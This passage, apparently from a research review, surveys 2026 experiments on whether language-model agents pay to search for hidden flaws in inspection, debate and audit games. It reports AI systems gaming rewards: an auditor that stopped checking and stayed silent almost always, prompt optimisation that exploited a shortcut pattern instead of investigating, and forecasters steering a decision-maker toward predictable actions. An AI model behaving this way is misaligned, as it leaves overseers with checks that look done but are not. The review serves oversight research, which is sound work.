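*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models respond to the price of information. In its game, each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and to do so it must give up an easy reward of 0.35 and pay a fee. It can then post a warning.

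In the most controlled version, a script plays the partner, and a query always leads to the team's success. This success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share of it. With a fee of 0.10, a model that cares only about its own reward should query if its share is above 45%. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted point:

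| Model | Queries when it would lose 0.05 | Queries when it would break even | Queries when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where querying would lose it reward. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46% of such decisions overall, so it followed the payoffs less closely than the table suggests. All five models could nearly always identify which choice would earn more reward. Fable 5 and Opus sometimes wrote in their reasoning that querying would lose them reward and that they aimed to keep the other agent from choosing the unsafe option.

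The agents' habit of searching against their own interest, which an overseer might welcome, depended heavily on the setting. When models played the whole game without a scripted partner, Fable 5 queried 56% of the time with no fee and 6% with a fee of 0.15.

In this version, two agents that both query do better than two that don't as long as the fee is below 0.30. But once the fee is above 0.15, each would gain by leaving the querying to the other. At a fee of 0.30, GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 70% of the time and Opus 46%, so they seem to have responded more to the pair's total reward than to their own. Responding to the total leads to more querying in a cooperative game, but it would lead to less in a zero-sum contest, because every query there lowers the pair's total.

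The decision was also easier than deciding whether to search for a hidden flaw, because every case had a hazard and a query always revealed it. An agent in the running example would have to keep paying for searches that usually find nothing.

### When optimization finds a shortcut

Malenfant then used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to avoid it. When Malenfant removed this pattern, Muse succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new instructions and 89% with the original ones. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, the rates were 0% and 100%, respectively.

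A critic that learned to recognise planted flaws by their style could likewise raise its score while investigating less.

Malenfant's remedy is to optimise on sets of cases that look identical but have different hidden hazards, which only a query can reveal. The method credits a query only if the query improves the outcome by more than it costs. Muse and Opus then queried and succeeded in all three versions of the game. An overseer of code could similarly plant a flaw in one of two changes that look the same at a glance and behave differently only under a particular test.

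Malenfant's training experiments are also consistent with the need for exploration. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, initially queried less than 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone left it almost unchanged, but after it learned to imitate successful games, its team success rose from 0.9% to 65%. But the two methods rewarded different things, so the comparison isn't clean.

### An auditor that stopped checking

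*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model in a setup close to the inspection game. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor sees the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent.

Under the default rewards, the auditor got 1 for catching a bug and lost 1 for wrongly flagging correct code. It lost 0.15 for a test that missed a bug and 2 for an invalid test. If it stayed silent, it got 0.05 when the code was correct and nothing when it wasn't. Partway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time.

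Agarwal and colleagues explain this in line with the inspection game, saying that the auditor lost its reason to check as correct programs became common. But the solver still got about 60% of held-out problems wrong at the end of training, so a shortage of bugs probably isn't the whole explanation. At that error rate, an auditor that wrote only valid tests and never flagged correct code would earn more by writing a test than by staying silent if it could catch more than about 16% of bugs. If a tenth of its tests were invalid, it would have to catch nearly half. The auditor may have given up because it was too unreliable at the task. Training also used GRPO, so the 0.05 reward for silence may have had more influence than its size suggests.

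The rewards included no penalty for effort. The auditor always had the program in front of it, and it may have read the code carefully before deciding that a test was too risky. The experiment is therefore better evidence that penalties for mistakes can stop a checker from reporting bugs than that the effort of investigating, c, can. Because the auditor wasn't penalised for staying silent about a bug, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a random share of the unflagged answers to a judge and penalising the auditor for any bugs the judge finds.

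A simpler set of fixed rewards kept the auditor active but hardly improved the solver. The solver improved more with a controller that kept switching between eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had recently produced the best results. The share of held-out answers that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. Most of this improvement came from the solver declining problems it was likely to get wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of problems overall. The auditor caught fewer bugs than under the simpler rewards. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

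*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had language models play the inspection game for 150 rounds. The models played the employee, who decides whether to work, and an algorithm played the employer, who decides whether to inspect. This design can show how models respond to the threat of inspection, but not whether they would pay to inspect.

### Experiments in which nobody had to search

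Most experiments on debate and markets have given agents the evidence instead of requiring them to look for it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises debate experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate after hearing two opposing agents than after hearing one agent argue for a randomly assigned answer, and became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. But the debaters usually had the relevant passage in front of them while the judge did not. The experiments therefore tested whether debaters could present evidence, but not whether they would make the effort to find it.

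In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tried to train both sides of prover-estimator debate on claims about long texts, using models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and its errors kept fluctuating in all three. The smallest prover's behavior hardly changed, and the larger provers earned rewards close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

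Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. They also acknowledge that the models were small, the debates short and the rewards noisy, any of which could explain the failure. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The experiment illustrates that training may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. But it has little bearing on whether models investigate when doing so takes effort, because the estimator had the whole text in its prompt, faced no penalty for reading it, and couldn't decline to answer.

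The market-making study *From Competition to Coordination* reports more encouraging results without training the models. It prompted 16 models to play both market maker and trader on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Compared with the market maker's first answer, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models. The average change was −1 to 3 points for the GPT models and −1 to 5 for the Llama models. Some of the gains may have come from giving the market maker up to ten chances to reconsider. The trader had to argue in every round and had nothing to look up, so we can learn little from the study about whether a trader would pay for evidence.

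In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study spot checks. GPT-4.1 plays both a trader who wants a deal approved and a risk manager who approves or rejects it. The trader can attach claims that software can check, such as that the deal stays within a risk limit. With these claims, the manager approved over 96% of borderline deals that met the rules, compared with at most 9% without them. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules.

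Software triggered each audit at a set probability, so the risk manager never had to decide whether an audit was worthwhile. The trader's response to incentives is also unclear. When Bańka and Chudziak doubled the trader's reward for approval and halved its penalty for getting caught, the share of audits that failed stayed at a fifth. They conclude that audits deter cheating even when the temptation is strong. But in the main experiment, rule-breaking approvals were below 1% even without audits, so the payoffs may have had little effect on GPT-4.1's behavior.

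Hudson trained small neural networks, not language models, in a zero-sum contest. The networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose an action. A network trained alone learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training could also undo steering that a network had already learned.

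This is good evidence that training can pass on the incentives of a zero-sum score. However, Hudson's method directly calculates how a small change in a forecast would affect the decision and the score. The networks therefore didn't have to discover steering by trial and error, whereas a language model would have to discover the value of running tests that way. The networks were also given all their information and didn't have to gather it.

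### Can models find flaws when someone asks them to?

A model that fails to report a flaw may not have looked, or may have looked and missed it. FindTheFlaws helps separate these possibilities by measuring how well models find known errors when told to look for them. It contains solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones.

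Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from mid-2025. In most subjects, the best model for each dataset correctly identified the error in 69% to 87% of flawed solutions. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80%, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The hardest task was finding faulty reasoning in arguments that reached the right verdict about a program, where the best model succeeded 40% of the time and human experts 26%. More recent models would probably do better.

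The figures for most subjects are close to the 80% detection rate in the running example. But a much larger share of these solutions had flaws than in the example, often half or more, and nothing rewarded a model for skipping the search. GPT-4o was about as good as some other models at saying whether a science solution was flawed, but worse at naming the error. An overseer that only checks whether a critic's verdict is right could therefore overestimate how many flaws the critic has found.

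### An experiment that would isolate the incentive

None of these experiments measures whether competition makes an agent more willing to pay for a search that may find nothing. An experiment to measure this could use the code changes from the running example. The critic would see a short description of each change and would have to pay c to open the code and run tests. The researchers would insert flaws in a known share of changes, using pairs that look alike so that the critic couldn't guess which changes were flawed. They would also make the critic search a random sample of changes to measure its detection rate.

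They could then compare debates that differ only in who chooses the sides. With rewards of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the theory predicts these limits on what a debater will pay:

| Arrangement | Flaw rate 10% | Flaw rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned critic | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Debaters who choose their own answers | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At a flaw rate of 10% and a cost of 0.10, an assigned critic should therefore search, while debaters free to choose their answers should not. If both searched equally often, habit would explain this better than incentives. Doubling the rewards should double every limit in the table. In a further version, where the critic could stay out and receive zero, it should almost always do so, because it expects to lose most debates even if it searches.

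The researchers should run each version with models that only read about the payoffs and with models trained on them. Some of the trained models should start out searching often and others hardly at all. If only the models that started out searching often learned to search when it increased their reward, the problem would be exploration, and larger rewards alone might not solve it. Training should begin against a fixed defender to keep the flaw rate constant. Letting the defender learn too would then show whether flaws and searches rise and fall in cycles, as they can in the inspection game.
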